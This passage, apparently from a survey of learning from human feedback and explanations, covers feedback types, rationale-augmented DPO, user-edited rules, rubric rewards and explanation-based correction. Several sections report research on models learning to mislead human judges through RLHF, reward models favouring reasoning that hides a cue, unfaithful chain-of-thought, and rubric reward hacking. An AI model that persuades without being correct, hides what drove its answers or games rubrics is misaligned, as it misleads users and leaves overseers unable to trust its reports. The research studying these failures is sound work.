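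Older critiquing systems let users object to a recommended item or to content attached to it, such as a snippet from a review. Users can state objections more precisely this way, but only about properties the system represents. Ghazimatin and colleagues argue that few users would fill in forms about such properties. Their experiment didn't include a critiquing system, so it doesn't show which approach gives better recommendations.

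### Six types of feedback on the same tasks

Metz and colleagues tested comparisons alongside five other types of feedback on ten simulated control tasks. Six tasks involved making a different kind of body walk, run or swim, one involved moving an object with a robot arm, and three involved driving. A program simulated the user.

| Type | What the program supplied |
|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a stretch of behaviour |
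| Comparison | The better of two stretches |
| Demonstration | A stretch of behaviour by an expert agent |
| Correction | An expert agent's improvement on a given stretch |
| Description | A value for a group of similar situations and actions |
| Descriptive preference | The better of two such groups |

For each type, they trained a reward model on 10,000 pieces of feedback, then trained a new agent to maximise the reward model's score. The two descriptive types generally produced the best agents, and other types often matched or beat comparisons. The ranking of the types depended on the task, with demonstrations working best for the swimming body. On that task and one of the walking tasks, agents trained on feedback did much worse than those trained on the true reward.

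Metz and colleagues then added errors to the simulated user's judgements. Descriptions were the most robust overall, while reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more of their agreement with the true reward. Moderate noise sometimes produced a better agent, especially with corrections. The researchers suggest that the noise stops the reward model from fitting tiny differences between similar stretches. When they instead reduced the amount of feedback, comparisons still worked relatively well, while performance dropped more with ratings and descriptions.

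Combining feedback types gave mixed results. Averaging all six reward models matched the best single type on one running task but did no better than the average type on a walking task. In preliminary tests, combinations of two or three types did better when they left out corrections, the weakest type in those tests. Adding a type of feedback can therefore make the result worse, so developers have to test the combination.

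The ranking of feedback types reflects the information in each message more than what people can provide. The simulated descriptions gave the learner the average true reward of each group of situations, which is close to giving it the answer as a number. No person could give accurate values for 10,000 such groups. The comparisons were also unusually clean, because the program left out pairs of nearly equal quality and its errors mostly affected close calls. People also make errors that don't depend on how close the pair is, such as misreading the question or clicking the wrong button.

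A reward model's agreement with the true reward did not reliably predict how well the agent performed. On one task, agents came close to expert performance with reward models that agreed only weakly with the true reward. On another, agents performed poorly even though their reward models agreed closely with it. Any system that learns from preferences could have this problem, so a reward model that predicts users' choices between explanations could still fail to improve anything when developers train with it.

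### Adding a reason to the choice

If a choice doesn't say why, the obvious remedy is to attach a reason. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, did this for language models by extending direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on people's choices without a separate reward model. DPO puts the following score for each response into the Bradley–Terry formula:

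score = β × log(probability under the model in training ÷ probability under the original model)

If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves the probability of the other, and β is 0.5, the two scores differ by 0.69 and the predicted preference is 67%. Just and colleagues add a second term, weighted by a number γ, that rewards the model for writing the reason when it is given both responses and told which one was preferred.

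There were 12,000 pairs available for training, and GPT-4o judged which model gave the better response. Ordinary DPO's win rate against the starting model levelled off at about 60% after 9,000 pairs. The model trained with reasons reached that rate after 3,000 pairs and later passed 66%. It also beat the DPO model in more than 60% of comparisons on both datasets.

The content of the reasons mattered. When the researchers shuffled the reasons so that each one belonged to a different pair, the model trained on them won less than 1% of comparisons against the model trained on correctly matched reasons. A model trained on reasons with their meaning reversed won 10%. The model learned faster from general reasons, such as that a response was clearer or more concise, than from detailed ones, probably because general reasons apply to many pairs.

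On one dataset, responses from the model trained with reasons were less than a fifth as long as those from the DPO model, so GPT-4o may have favored shorter responses. Training with reasons also raised accuracy on a set of trivia questions by only 0.8 to 1.6 points over DPO. More importantly, language models wrote all the reasons after the choices were made. These reasons are plausible guesses and may differ from the ones people had when they chose. The experiment shows that a good reason can make a choice more useful for training, but it doesn't show that users' own reasons would.

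A reward model can also write reasons for its scores. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) uses people's comparisons to train ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models and a second kind that writes a critique of a response before scoring it. The second kind worked only when the developers started from a language model that reasons before it responds, not from a standard one.

### Do comparisons reward persuasive explanations?

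A person who compares two explained answers can reward only what looks right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on such approval makes models more convincing without making them more correct. In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a long story and argued for its answer, which people had three minutes to judge. In another, it wrote a program, which people had ten minutes to judge.

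One version of the question-answering model learned from a reward model built on people's comparisons of chatbots. After training, people approved its answers 9.4 percentage points more often, but the answers were barely more likely to be correct. Among questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The question-answering models had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence. In the programming task, approval rose by 14.3 points, again with little change in correctness, and the programs became harder to read. This result is weaker evidence about comparisons, because the reward was whether the program passed two simple tests.

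Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenge these findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They inspected the code and found that the reward model did not receive the story, so it could score an argument only on how it sounded. The question-answering model received a version of the story cut so short that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. When they reran the original set-up, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

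They then repeated the experiment with the chatbot reward model, a newer language model that wrote out its reasoning, and the full story for both models. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. Most of this gain came from restoring the missing text, since the newer model's accuracy stayed near chance with the shortened stories. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real judges often cannot check long documents either.

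The criticism undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF produces effects of this size. But Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the study with people or rerun the programming task, where the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. They also accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in deployed systems that learned from users' feedback. Both experiments fit a narrower conclusion, that a judge's choices reward persuasion when the judge lacks the information to check the answer, and reward correctness much more when the judge has it.

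Users usually can't tell from an explanation whether the stated reason produced the model's answer. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) tested this with mathematics problems whose prompts contained the solution and an instruction not to use it. For each problem, a reward model picked the best of 16 sampled responses. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that admitted using the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

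Much of that rise in accuracy was legitimate, because the reward model also chose better answers when the solution was absent. The advantage from having the solution shrank from 18.8 points to 15.0. The second task, in which the model had to fill in a pronoun without relying on stereotypes about the profession in the sentence, gives clearer evidence of harm. Selection by the reward model increased the effect of naming a profession from 7.6 points to 20.9, but admissions rose by only seven points.

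Ferreira and colleagues also used DPO to train the language model on the reward model's choices. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if it did not mention the forbidden cue even though the answer followed the cue and changed when the cue was removed. The table gives the results for the larger of their two reward models, with each question judged by the majority of 16 responses.

| Training | Mathematics | Pronouns |
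|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 14.1% |
| On the reward model's choices | 33.9% | 25.0% |
| On its choices after a warning about any changed answer | 35.2% | 7.5% |
| On its choices after a warning about answers that changed towards the cue | 32.5% | 11.7% |

The smaller reward model had a similar effect in mathematics but reduced unfaithful explanations of pronouns to 9.8%, so the harm is not inevitable. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found the same tendency in a different judge. When GPT-4o acted as a reward model, it preferred responses that hid the cue behind their answer over responses that admitted it. It did so in 63% of cases for one reasoning model and 71% for another. Part of this preference may be reasonable, since some prompts told the model to ignore the cue and an admission shows that it disobeyed. But GPT-4o also strongly preferred the response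 that hid the cue in two cases where the prompt gave no such instruction.

The last two rows of the table show a partial remedy. Before the reward model scores a response, a program reruns the question without the cue and checks whether the answer changes. If the answer changes, the program adds a sentence to the response saying that the model used the cue. The reward model can then penalise use of the cue even when the original response didn't mention it. This worked well for pronouns and hardly at all for mathematics. It also requires developers to know in advance which cue to remove.

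## When do rules written or edited by users take effect?

A user's rule can take effect on the next case if a program checks the rule before returning the model's answer. If developers turn the rule into training data, it takes effect only after retraining, and less predictably. But retraining can change the model's decisions on similar cases that the rule doesn't cover.

Suppose a bank trains a loan model on its past decisions. An explanation tool summarises part of the model's behaviour as "approve if age is above 30, income is above 50,000 and the applicant has a master's degree". The bank then lowers the minimum age, so a loan officer changes 30 to 26 in the rule. The model still follows the old decisions and may reject a qualified applicant of 28.

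### Overriding the model

The example comes from Daly, Mattetti and colleagues (2022), in *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations*, who built the overlay for edited rules mentioned earlier. It handles each applicant as follows:

1. The model makes a prediction, and the explanation tool finds the extracted rules that match it.
2. The overlay looks for edits to those rules. If none applies, it checks all the other edits, since an applicant of 28 does not meet the original rule.
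3. If the applicant meets the edited rule, the overlay expects that rule's answer, "approve". If the applicant meets only the original rule, it expects the opposite answer.
4. If the model's prediction is the expected one, the overlay returns it.
5. Otherwise, the overlay moves the applicant across the old boundary, for example by changing the age from 28 to 31, and runs the model again.

The "soft" version returns the model's new prediction, and the "hard" version returns the rule's answer. Suppose the applicant has large debts, which the rule doesn't mention. If the model would reject a 31-year-old with the same debts, the soft version rejects the applicant and the hard version approves the loan. The soft version still uses what the model has learned about debt. The hard version suits rules that the bank must always follow, such as legal requirements.

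Daly and colleagues tested both versions on four standard datasets with simulated users. The soft version improved accuracy between retrainings and usually did better than the hard one. The hard version did better on tic-tac-toe, where fixed rules determine the right answer. It also did better when the model had seen only 2% of the data, and it quickly overtook a model retrained on batches of ten new labels. But the simulated users' rules came from a program that had learned from all the data, including the test cases, so a real expert's rules would probably help less.

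The soft version can also fail because an extracted rule only approximates the model. If the model actually starts approving applicants like this one at 35, changing the age to 31 has no effect. Teso and colleagues note that covering more of a model's behaviour takes more rules, and narrower ones, which makes the explanation harder to read. Extracted rules can also contradict each other. In one of Daly and colleagues' examples, the rules predict whether a bank's customers will open a deposit account, and a customer whose last sales call lasted 300 seconds can meet both the "yes" rule and the "no" rule.

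### Retraining on examples that fit the rule

Alkan, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *FROTE*, put the edit into the model itself by generating training examples that follow it. Applied to the loan rule, their method has five steps:

1. If the bank allows it, relabel past applications that meet the edited rule but have a different outcome.
2. Choose some of the applications that meet the rule as starting points. If there are fewer than six, drop conditions from the rule until there are enough.
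3. Create a synthetic applicant from each starting point and one of its five nearest neighbours. Two applicants aged 27 and 29 might produce one aged 28. Make sure the new applicant meets the full rule, and label it "approve".
4. Retrain the model, then measure its agreement with the rule on the cases the rule covers and its accuracy on all others.
5. Keep the new examples if the combined score improves. Repeat until the program reaches a set limit.

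Adding the generated examples gave better results than relabelling alone. They helped most when no training example met the rule, and they helped logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, more than classifiers based on decision trees. On a set of wine ratings, they raised logistic regression's agreement with the rules by 35 percentage points on average, but its F1 on other cases fell by 2.3 points.

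Alkan and colleagues also compared FROTE with the overlay on three datasets, using three kinds of classifier. FROTE had the best combined score in eight of the nine comparisons. The table shows the changes in percentage points for logistic regression on a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms.

| Method | Agreement with the edited rules | F1 on other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Soft overlay | +4.6 | −0.1 |
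| Hard overlay | +20.2 | −16.8 |
| FROTE | +4.9 | 0.0 |

The hard overlay probably did so much damage because it reverses the model's answer whenever a case meets only the original rule. Lowering the age from 30 to 26 can't cause this, since everyone who met the old rule also meets the new one. Alkan and colleagues, however, simulated users by altering rules at random, for example by reversing a comparison. If "above 30" became "below 30", the hard overlay would reject every older applicant who had met the original rule. Real users would rarely make such edits, so the overlay would do less damage in ordinary use than it did in this comparison.

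### Using rules to label new data

Rules can also label unlabelled data. In *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017), experts write short programs that each label an example or abstain. Snorkel estimates how reliable each rule is, combines the rules' labels into a probability for each example, and trains a classifier on the result.

Comparing how often the rules agree can provide an estimate of their reliability without correct labels. Suppose three rules always give a yes or no and make their mistakes independently. Let a_i be the probability that rule i is right, and let c_i = 2a_i − 1. For any two rules i and j, the share of cases on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree is c_i × c_j.

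If rules A and B agree on 74% of cases, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%, the three products are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. It follows that

c_A² = 0.48 × 0.16 ÷ 0.12 = 0.64

so c_A is 0.8 and rule A is right 90% of the time, assuming it does better than chance. In the same way, B is right 80% of the time and C 60%. If A says "approve" while B and C say "reject", a majority vote would reject the applicant. Weighted by reliability, the odds of "approve" being right are 9 × 0.25 × 0.67 = 1.5, or a probability of 60%. Snorkel fits a more general model that also handles abstentions and rules that tend to make the same mistakes.

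The final classifier can recognise cases that no rule covers. In a test on finding chemical reactions in research papers, the combined rules found 21.6% of the reactions, and the classifier trained on the rules' labels found 39.2%. In another test, rules about the text of radiology reports were used to label the matching X-rays. A classifier trained on those labels, which saw only the images, scored 72.0 on a measure where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. One trained on labels made by hand scored 76.2.

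Ratner and colleagues also taught biomedical researchers to write rules for finding married couples in news articles. After a day that included two and a half hours of writing rules, 14 participants' classifiers had an average F1 of 30.4. Training on seven hours of crowdworker labelling (about 2,500 labels) gave an F1 of 20.9. All the participants could already program.

*Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations* (Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues, 2018) let people write the rules in ordinary sentences. An annotator labels a sentence as describing a married couple and adds, for example, "because the phrase 'her husband' is within three words of person 2". A program translates the explanation into several possible rules and discards any that mislabel the annotator's own example, give every example the same label or duplicate another rule. The remaining rules then label new data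 much as in Snorkel. The table gives the classifiers' F1 scores. Writing 30 explanations took about as long as giving 60 labels.

| Task | 30 explanations | 60 labels | Labels needed to match the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find married couples | 50.1 | 15.9 | 3,000 to 10,000 |
| Find chemicals that cause a disease | 42.3 | 32.6 | 1,000 to 3,000 |
| Find enzymes that act on a protein | 47.3 | 42.1 | 150 to 300 |

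Graduate students wrote the explanations for the first task, those for the second were translated into English from existing programmed rules, and experts in the field wrote those for the third. Both methods required more labelling than the table suggests, because they also used between 773 and 2,796 labelled examples to choose their training settings.

Translation errors hardly mattered. Replacing the program's translations with perfect ones raised the average F1 only from 46.6 to 46.8. But the users' rules were often inaccurate. One rule labeled a couple as married if "husband" came right before the first person's name. The program translated it correctly, but the rule was right only 13.6% of the time. Changing "first" to "second" raised its accuracy to 66.2%.

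This way of using rules is poorly suited to the loan officer's edit because Snorkel estimates each rule's reliability from its agreement with the others. If most of the bank's other rules reflect the old policy, Snorkel will rate the edited rule as unreliable.

### The same edit in three systems

The table shows what would happen to three applicants with a master's degree after the officer lowers the age limit to 26.

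| Applicant | Overlay | Retraining on generated examples | Rules used as labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 28, income 60,000 | Immediate approval in the hard version; in the soft version, only if the model would approve the same person at 31 | Probable approval after retraining | Approval after retraining, unless other rules outweigh the edit |
| Aged 28, income 49,000 | No change | Possible approval, because the case resembles the generated ones | Possible approval, for the same reason |
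| Aged 55, income 20,000 | No change | Small risk of a new error | Depends on how well the other rules cover such applicants |

A bank can use an overlay on the day a policy changes and retrain the model later. Alkan and colleagues recommend this because a large collection of edits becomes hard to maintain and can slow each decision.

### When rules conflict or cover too much

Suppose another officer adds "reject anyone who has been in their job for less than a year". A well-paid graduate of 28 who started work six months ago meets the conditions of both this rule and the edited one. Daly and colleagues assume that such conflicts do not occur. Alkan and colleagues suggest removing the overlap from both rules, asking the two experts who wrote them to agree, or writing a separate rule for the overlap that gives each answer a probability. With equal probabilities, half of the generated examples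 in the overlap would be labelled "approve" and half "reject". Conflicts become harder to avoid as more rules are added. For some datasets, Alkan and colleagues could not find 15 or 20 compatible rules among 500 generated ones.

Probabilities can also help when the rule conflicts with the data. Alkan and colleagues simulated an expert who announces a change that never happens. On two of three datasets, predictions for the cases covered by the rule were more accurate when 40–80% of the generated examples followed it than when all of them did. On the third, the difference was small. In practice, a developer wouldn't know which percentage to choose, and Teso and colleagues point out that experts struggle to state such probabilities.

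When a rule is too broad, it is often because it leaves out an exception. The officer's rule doesn't mention bankruptcy, so a hard overlay would approve a bankrupt applicant who meets the rule's conditions. The officer could add "and not bankrupt", but only if they think of that exception. A soft overlay may still reject the applicant if the model has learned the exception from past decisions.

### Rules about concepts

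The loan officer can edit the age limit because age is a column in the bank's data. An image classifier usually has no separate input for colour, and masking a grey cube would exclude its shape as well as its colour.

Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, made rules about colour possible by splitting the classifier into two networks. The first lists the shape, size, material and colour of each object in a picture, and the second predicts the class from this list. An explanation loss can then penalise the use of a single property, such as "grey", in every picture.

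The test used computer-generated scenes. Every picture in one class contained a large cube and a large cylinder, and the cube was always grey in training but could be any colour in the test. With three classes, perfect outlines of the relevant objects raised an ordinary network's test accuracy only from 70.3% to 70.8%. The split classifier scored 81.7% without feedback and 91.3% when a simulated user supplied the correct definition of each class. Outlines helped more in a version with seven classes, raising the ordinary network's accuracy from 84.5% to 89.3%.

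The researchers also tried a single rule for all pictures, that grey is never a reason. Accuracy on the class with the cube rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%, so average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%. Results varied considerably between runs, but a rule that improves accuracy on one class can reduce it on others. The broader rule "never use colour" would be wrong here, because a large blue sphere and a small yellow one define the third class.

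This approach also requires a network that can already recognise the relevant properties. Stammer and colleagues trained theirs on scenes with every object's properties labelled, and such labels are much harder to obtain for real photographs.

### Corrections in plain words

Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, let developers correct a language model with sentences such as "If food is described as bomb, then food is good". The model was T5, which they had trained to judge whether reviews are positive. One added component estimates the probability g that the condition holds for a given review, and another predicts the answer with the correction taken into account. The system combines this with the original prediction:

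final prediction = g × (prediction with the correction) + (1 − g) × (original prediction)

Suppose the model gives "The tacos were the bomb" a 30% probability of being positive. If g is 0.9 and the corrected prediction is 95%, the result is 88.5%. For "The police found a bomb in the restaurant", g should be close to zero, so the original prediction would hardly change.

The researchers trained the added components on artificial examples, then wrote corrections for real reviews after reading 10 to 20 of the model's errors. To test control over the model, they used reviews that praised the food but not the service, or the reverse, with corrections stating which should decide the answer. The model's answers matched the correction in 79.6% of the cases where one applied, up from 52.1%. When a correction did not apply, 99.4% of predictions stayed the same.

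Adding the correction to the model's input worked much worse than Murty and colleagues' system. With corrections for slang such as "bomb", accuracy fell from 100% to 70.1% on sentences that used the same words literally, while their system kept it at 100%. Today's language models follow instructions much better than T5, but a system that adds rules to the input still has to keep them from affecting unrelated cases.

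On a test of whether two people are married, seven corrections together raised F1 from 65.5 to 72.9, but six of the seven lowered it when used alone. The system often overestimated how well a single correction applied, but with all seven available it could pick the best match. It can use only one correction at a time, so it cannot combine "caviar is a kind of food" with a rule about food. Murty and colleagues expect it to handle new types of correction poorly, such as those that require counting.

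### Training language models on written criteria

Developers of language models now often write rules as a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes how rubrics were first used to evaluate models and later to provide rewards for training them. A criterion can apply to the model's reasoning as well as its answer.

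Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters in this way. Each question has its own list of 7 to 20 criteria. A second language model checks which of them a response meets, and the reward is

r = (total weight of the criteria met) ÷ (total weight of all criteria)

Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those about avoiding a common error 0.9. If there is one criterion of each kind and a response meets all but the important one, it scores 2.2 ÷ 2.9, or 0.76. In another version, which usually worked better, the second model reads the criteria and gives one overall score.

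The table compares rewards used in training on about 3,500 medical questions. The test used 1,000 other questions from HealthBench, where doctors wrote the criteria. All rubric results are for the version with one overall score.

| Basis of the reward | Test score |
|---|---|
| Overall rating, no criteria | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria by a language model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
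| Criteria by doctors | 34.8% |
| Criteria by a language model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Models trained on criteria for some questions also did better on new ones. The test on new questions favours rubrics because it uses one to score responses. On multiple-choice science questions, which are scored without a rubric, rubric training gave accuracy up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than training on overall ratings. A single generic list, with criteria such as "the response is concise", did worse than lists written for each question.

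Language models wrote criteria about as useful as the doctors' only when they had a reference answer, so they still depended on someone else's knowledge. *RubricRAG* (2026) finds that lists models write without examples miss much of the clinical detail in human ones. In *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, criteria revised by people were generally stricter than a model's. But automatic methods are improving. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) generates several lists, keeps the one that best separates good responses from bad, and then adds missing criteria and removes weak ones. Its scores agreed with those from experts' lists 9% better than the best competing method's. *RubricArmor* (2026) reports that training on model-written criteria for 2,000 real user requests improved all three models tested.

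Criteria written by experts may produce only a small gain. In *Autorubric* (2026), training on 80% of 402 prompts raised the average score on the remaining 20% from 0.756 to 0.795. This gain may be overstated, because the researchers also used the held-out prompts to choose the best version of the model.

A model can also meet a rubric's criteria while its responses get worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found this even with strong judges that applied the rubric carefully. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that in that study, the judge using the rubric preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on things a response should include, so the model learned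 to write longer responses that made more claims. A model can easily meet a criterion such as "advises the user to see a doctor" by adding a standard sentence at the end.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for a related problem by having a stronger judge regrade responses to unfamiliar prompts during training. If the training judge gives much higher scores than the stronger one, the model has probably learned to exploit the training judge's mistakes. But both judges use the same rubric, so the comparison can't reveal a missing criterion. Finding one requires people or models to judge the responses without the rubric.

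## When does the explanation improve while the behaviour stays the same?

A model can satisfy a rubric without giving better responses, and it can match a user's correction to an explanation without changing how it reaches its answers. The argument that correcting explanations corrects models has three premises:

1. The explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the answer.
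2. Training on the correction changes the computation behind the explanation, in the way the user intended.
3. The change carries over to inputs that nobody has corrected.

If the explanation isn't faithful to the model's computation, the user is correcting the wrong thing. If training doesn't change that computation as intended, the model may only learn to produce a different explanation, or may become more accurate for an unrelated reason. If the change doesn't carry over to new examples, the correction helps only with those the user has already seen.

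### Two highlights of the same model

Explanation methods can disagree about a model because they measure different things. Suppose a classifier's benign score depends only on the colour strength of a patch. The score equals the strength up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. One photograph has a patch with a strength of 2.

| Method | What it measures | Result for the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The effect of a slight change in the colour | 0 |
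| Removal | The effect of taking the patch away | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | The average gradient between no patch and this one, times the strength | 0.5 × 2 = 1 |

The gradient method leaves the patch unshaded even though the patch alone determines the answer, and a penalty on gradients would also be zero. A network can therefore satisfy the penalty while still using the patch, by making its score flat around each training photograph.

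In *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023) measured how much of the grey squares different highlights covered on the digit images. The last column is for a network trained with penalties on gradients, Grad-CAM and influence functions together.

| Measure | No feedback | Gradient penalty | Three penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square covered: gradients | 23.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
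| Square covered: integrated gradients | 41.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Square covered: Grad-CAM | 38.7% | 13.3% | 3.5% |
| Square covered: LIME | 59.8% | 32.1% | 27.9% |
| Accuracy with random squares | 78.9% | 98.8% | 98.3% |

The paper interprets the remaining LIME and Grad-CAM shading as a sign that the corrected network still relies on the squares. But the network with the gradient penalty was as accurate as one trained without squares, so the shading probably overstates that reliance. On the clothing images, the shading was clear of the squares after the Grad-CAM penalty, but accuracy was low. The squares may not be the cause, because the penalised network reached only 90.2% on its training images, against 98.7% for a network trained without squares. The penalty may have made it a worse classifier in general.

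Penalising several kinds of explanation at once protects against choosing a bad one. On the clothing images, adding the gradient penalty to the Grad-CAM penalty raised accuracy from 78.6% to 86.9%, but the gradient penalty alone reached 89.4%. Using all three penalties gave cleaner highlights but slightly lower accuracy, at 88.4%.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Researchers often test whether written reasoning is faithful by planting a hint in a multiple-choice question. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint influenced it, and they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Anthropic ran this test on two reasoning models in 2025. Its summary, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Anthropic cautions that these questions didn't require written reasoning,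 so the results may not apply to tasks that do.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than model size did. Young also judged the reasoning in the same 10,276 responses in three ways, and the resulting rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

Users may see even less than these figures suggest, because many products show the answer without the full reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorted 10,506 responses that a hint had influenced. In 55.4% of them, the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in another 11.8% it appeared in neither. A user who read only the answer would have seen no sign of the hint in about two thirds of cases. The study searched for keywords, so some of the reasoning it counted may have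 mentioned the hint without admitting its influence.

The written steps can also be wrong when the answer is right. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes models that made an error in their reasoning and corrected it without writing the correction down. In the pencil problem, such a model might write "144 − 30 = 124" but calculate the rest from 114. If a user marked that line as wrong, training could correct the text without affecting the calculation that produced the answer.

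*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) distinguishes mentioning a hint from depending on the written steps. Researchers test dependence by inserting an error into the reasoning and letting the model continue. The paper finds that larger models follow their steps more closely, but it also cites an experiment on 13 models in which larger ones lost much less accuracy when researchers inserted errors into their mathematics. The larger models may have noticed and repaired the errors, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that a model ignored its reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) finds that task difficulty affects how much the reasoning shapes the answer.

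Training against what written reasoning reveals can remove the sign of a fault and leave the fault in place.

### When random highlights work just as well

A correction can raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to what the user marked. HINT, which trains a network to rank parts of a photograph as people do, improved accuracy on questions whose common answers differed between training and test. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with useless highlights. They reversed the human scores in one version, so that the regions people had ignored ranked highest, and drew new random scores in every round of training in another.

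| Highlights used in training | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy when common answers change | Accuracy on the standard dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| Human | 73.9% | 48.2% | 61.3% |
| Reversed | 71.2% | 48.0% | 60.3% |
| Random | 71.9% | 48.1% | 59.4% |
| None, with a penalty on all answers | 78.0% | 48.9% | 62.6% |

Human highlights raised accuracy by 8.1 points when the common answers changed, but random highlights raised it by 8.0. Shrestha and colleagues argue that any of these highlights disrupts training enough to make the network lose habits such as answering "yellow" to questions about bananas. Losing those habits helps when the common answers change and hurts when they stay the same, which fits the last column.

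They tested this explanation with a method that uses no highlights. It adds a second training target that pulls the score of every answer, including the right one, towards zero. For an answer that is always correct, the best score falls from 1 to 0.5, so the network can't become fully confident in its habitual answers. Applying this to just 1% of the training questions produced the result in the last row.

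The human highlights improved the explanations. Networks trained on them relied on relevant regions more often than networks trained on reversed or random highlights. Even so, only 30% of HINT's correct answers relied most on one of the three regions that people considered most relevant.

*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) replies that the training and test data hid the benefit of good highlights. Many questions had no usable visual information for the right region. In GQA, another set of questions about photographs, the usual way of matching regions to objects marked 5.4 objects per question as relevant, when only 2.6 were. With better data, people's highlights might help more. But this doesn't explain why random highlights worked as well as human ones in the original experiment.

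#### The random-feedback control

Every study of feedback on explanations should include a comparison like this, because training with feedback changes more than the evidence a model uses. It adds a term to the objective or new examples to the data, and often more rounds of training and more settings to tune. Any of these can change accuracy. The effect of what the user said is

accuracy with real feedback − accuracy with random feedback

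and not the gain over a model that received no feedback. For HINT this effect is 0.1 points. The penalty on contextual decomposition, which kept most of its gain with arbitrary masks, had a similar problem.

The control with random marks needs the same amount of feedback, marks of the same size, and equally careful tuning as the real condition. Researchers must also check that the random marks are uninformative. Swapping marks between photographs preserves their size and shape, but if the shortcut is always in the same corner, the swapped marks still cover it.

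A method can pass this test, as when users' choices of concepts to delete improved a classifier and random deletions did not.

### Why corrections may not help with new cases

A model can apply an explanation of one case to another only if it can find the relevant explanation and work out what it means. Hase and Bansal (2021) studied this with an artificial task in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*. Each example is a list of numbers, and its label depends on which of two numbers, such as 80 and 40, appears more often. A code in the list stands for two pairs of numbers, and a second code determines which pair to count. The explanation gives the first code and both pairs.

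With 5,000 training examples and no explanations, the language model RoBERTa was about 62% accurate. When it could look up the explanations of earlier examples, its accuracy rose to more than 98%. With ten times as many examples but no explanations, it reached only 87%. But removing the first code from the lists reduced accuracy with explanations from 98.6% to 54.7%, because the model could no longer identify which explanations applied.

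Hase and Bansal then tested whether an explanation could steer the model away from a shortcut. During training, the two pairs always pointed to the same label, and the explanation named only the pair that mattered. The model still scored about 75% on test lists where the pairs often disagreed. A model that relied equally on both pairs would get the same score, since it would be right whenever they agreed and half the time when they didn't.

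Naming the right pair failed because the model received only extra numbers and had to learn what they meant from labels that fitted both pairs equally well. An explanation loss avoids this problem, as it did with Ross and colleagues' coloured images, because the developer decides in advance that the model should ignore a marked region.

Adding people's explanations did not significantly change accuracy on three real datasets. The task in one was to judge whether a sentence follows from another, and in the other two it was to identify how people or things mentioned in a sentence are related. The changes ranged from −0.35 to +0.63 points, while increasing one dataset from 5,000 to 10,000 examples added 1.28 points. Hase and Bansal suggest that explanations must contain something the model couldn't easily infer and must apply to other cases. They also suggest that the model must be able to find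 and interpret the explanations, and that the parts of the system that search for and use them must both work fairly well before joint training begins. Today's language models interpret written explanations much better than RoBERTa, but they can also infer more without them.

#### Matching people's evidence without better answers

*What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) found a similar gap with rationales that people marked in text. In its main test, MultiRC, a model reads a passage and judges whether an answer to a question is true. Most of the paper's models select evidence from the passage before judging the answer. In the table, "Match" is an F1 score for agreement with the text people marked.

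| Model | Match with people's evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the full text, selects nothing | – | 68.1% |
| Learns to select evidence without human marks | 22.2 | 67.2% |
| Learns to match people's marks | 46.5 | 67.0% |
| Best modified version | 57.1 | 71.2% |

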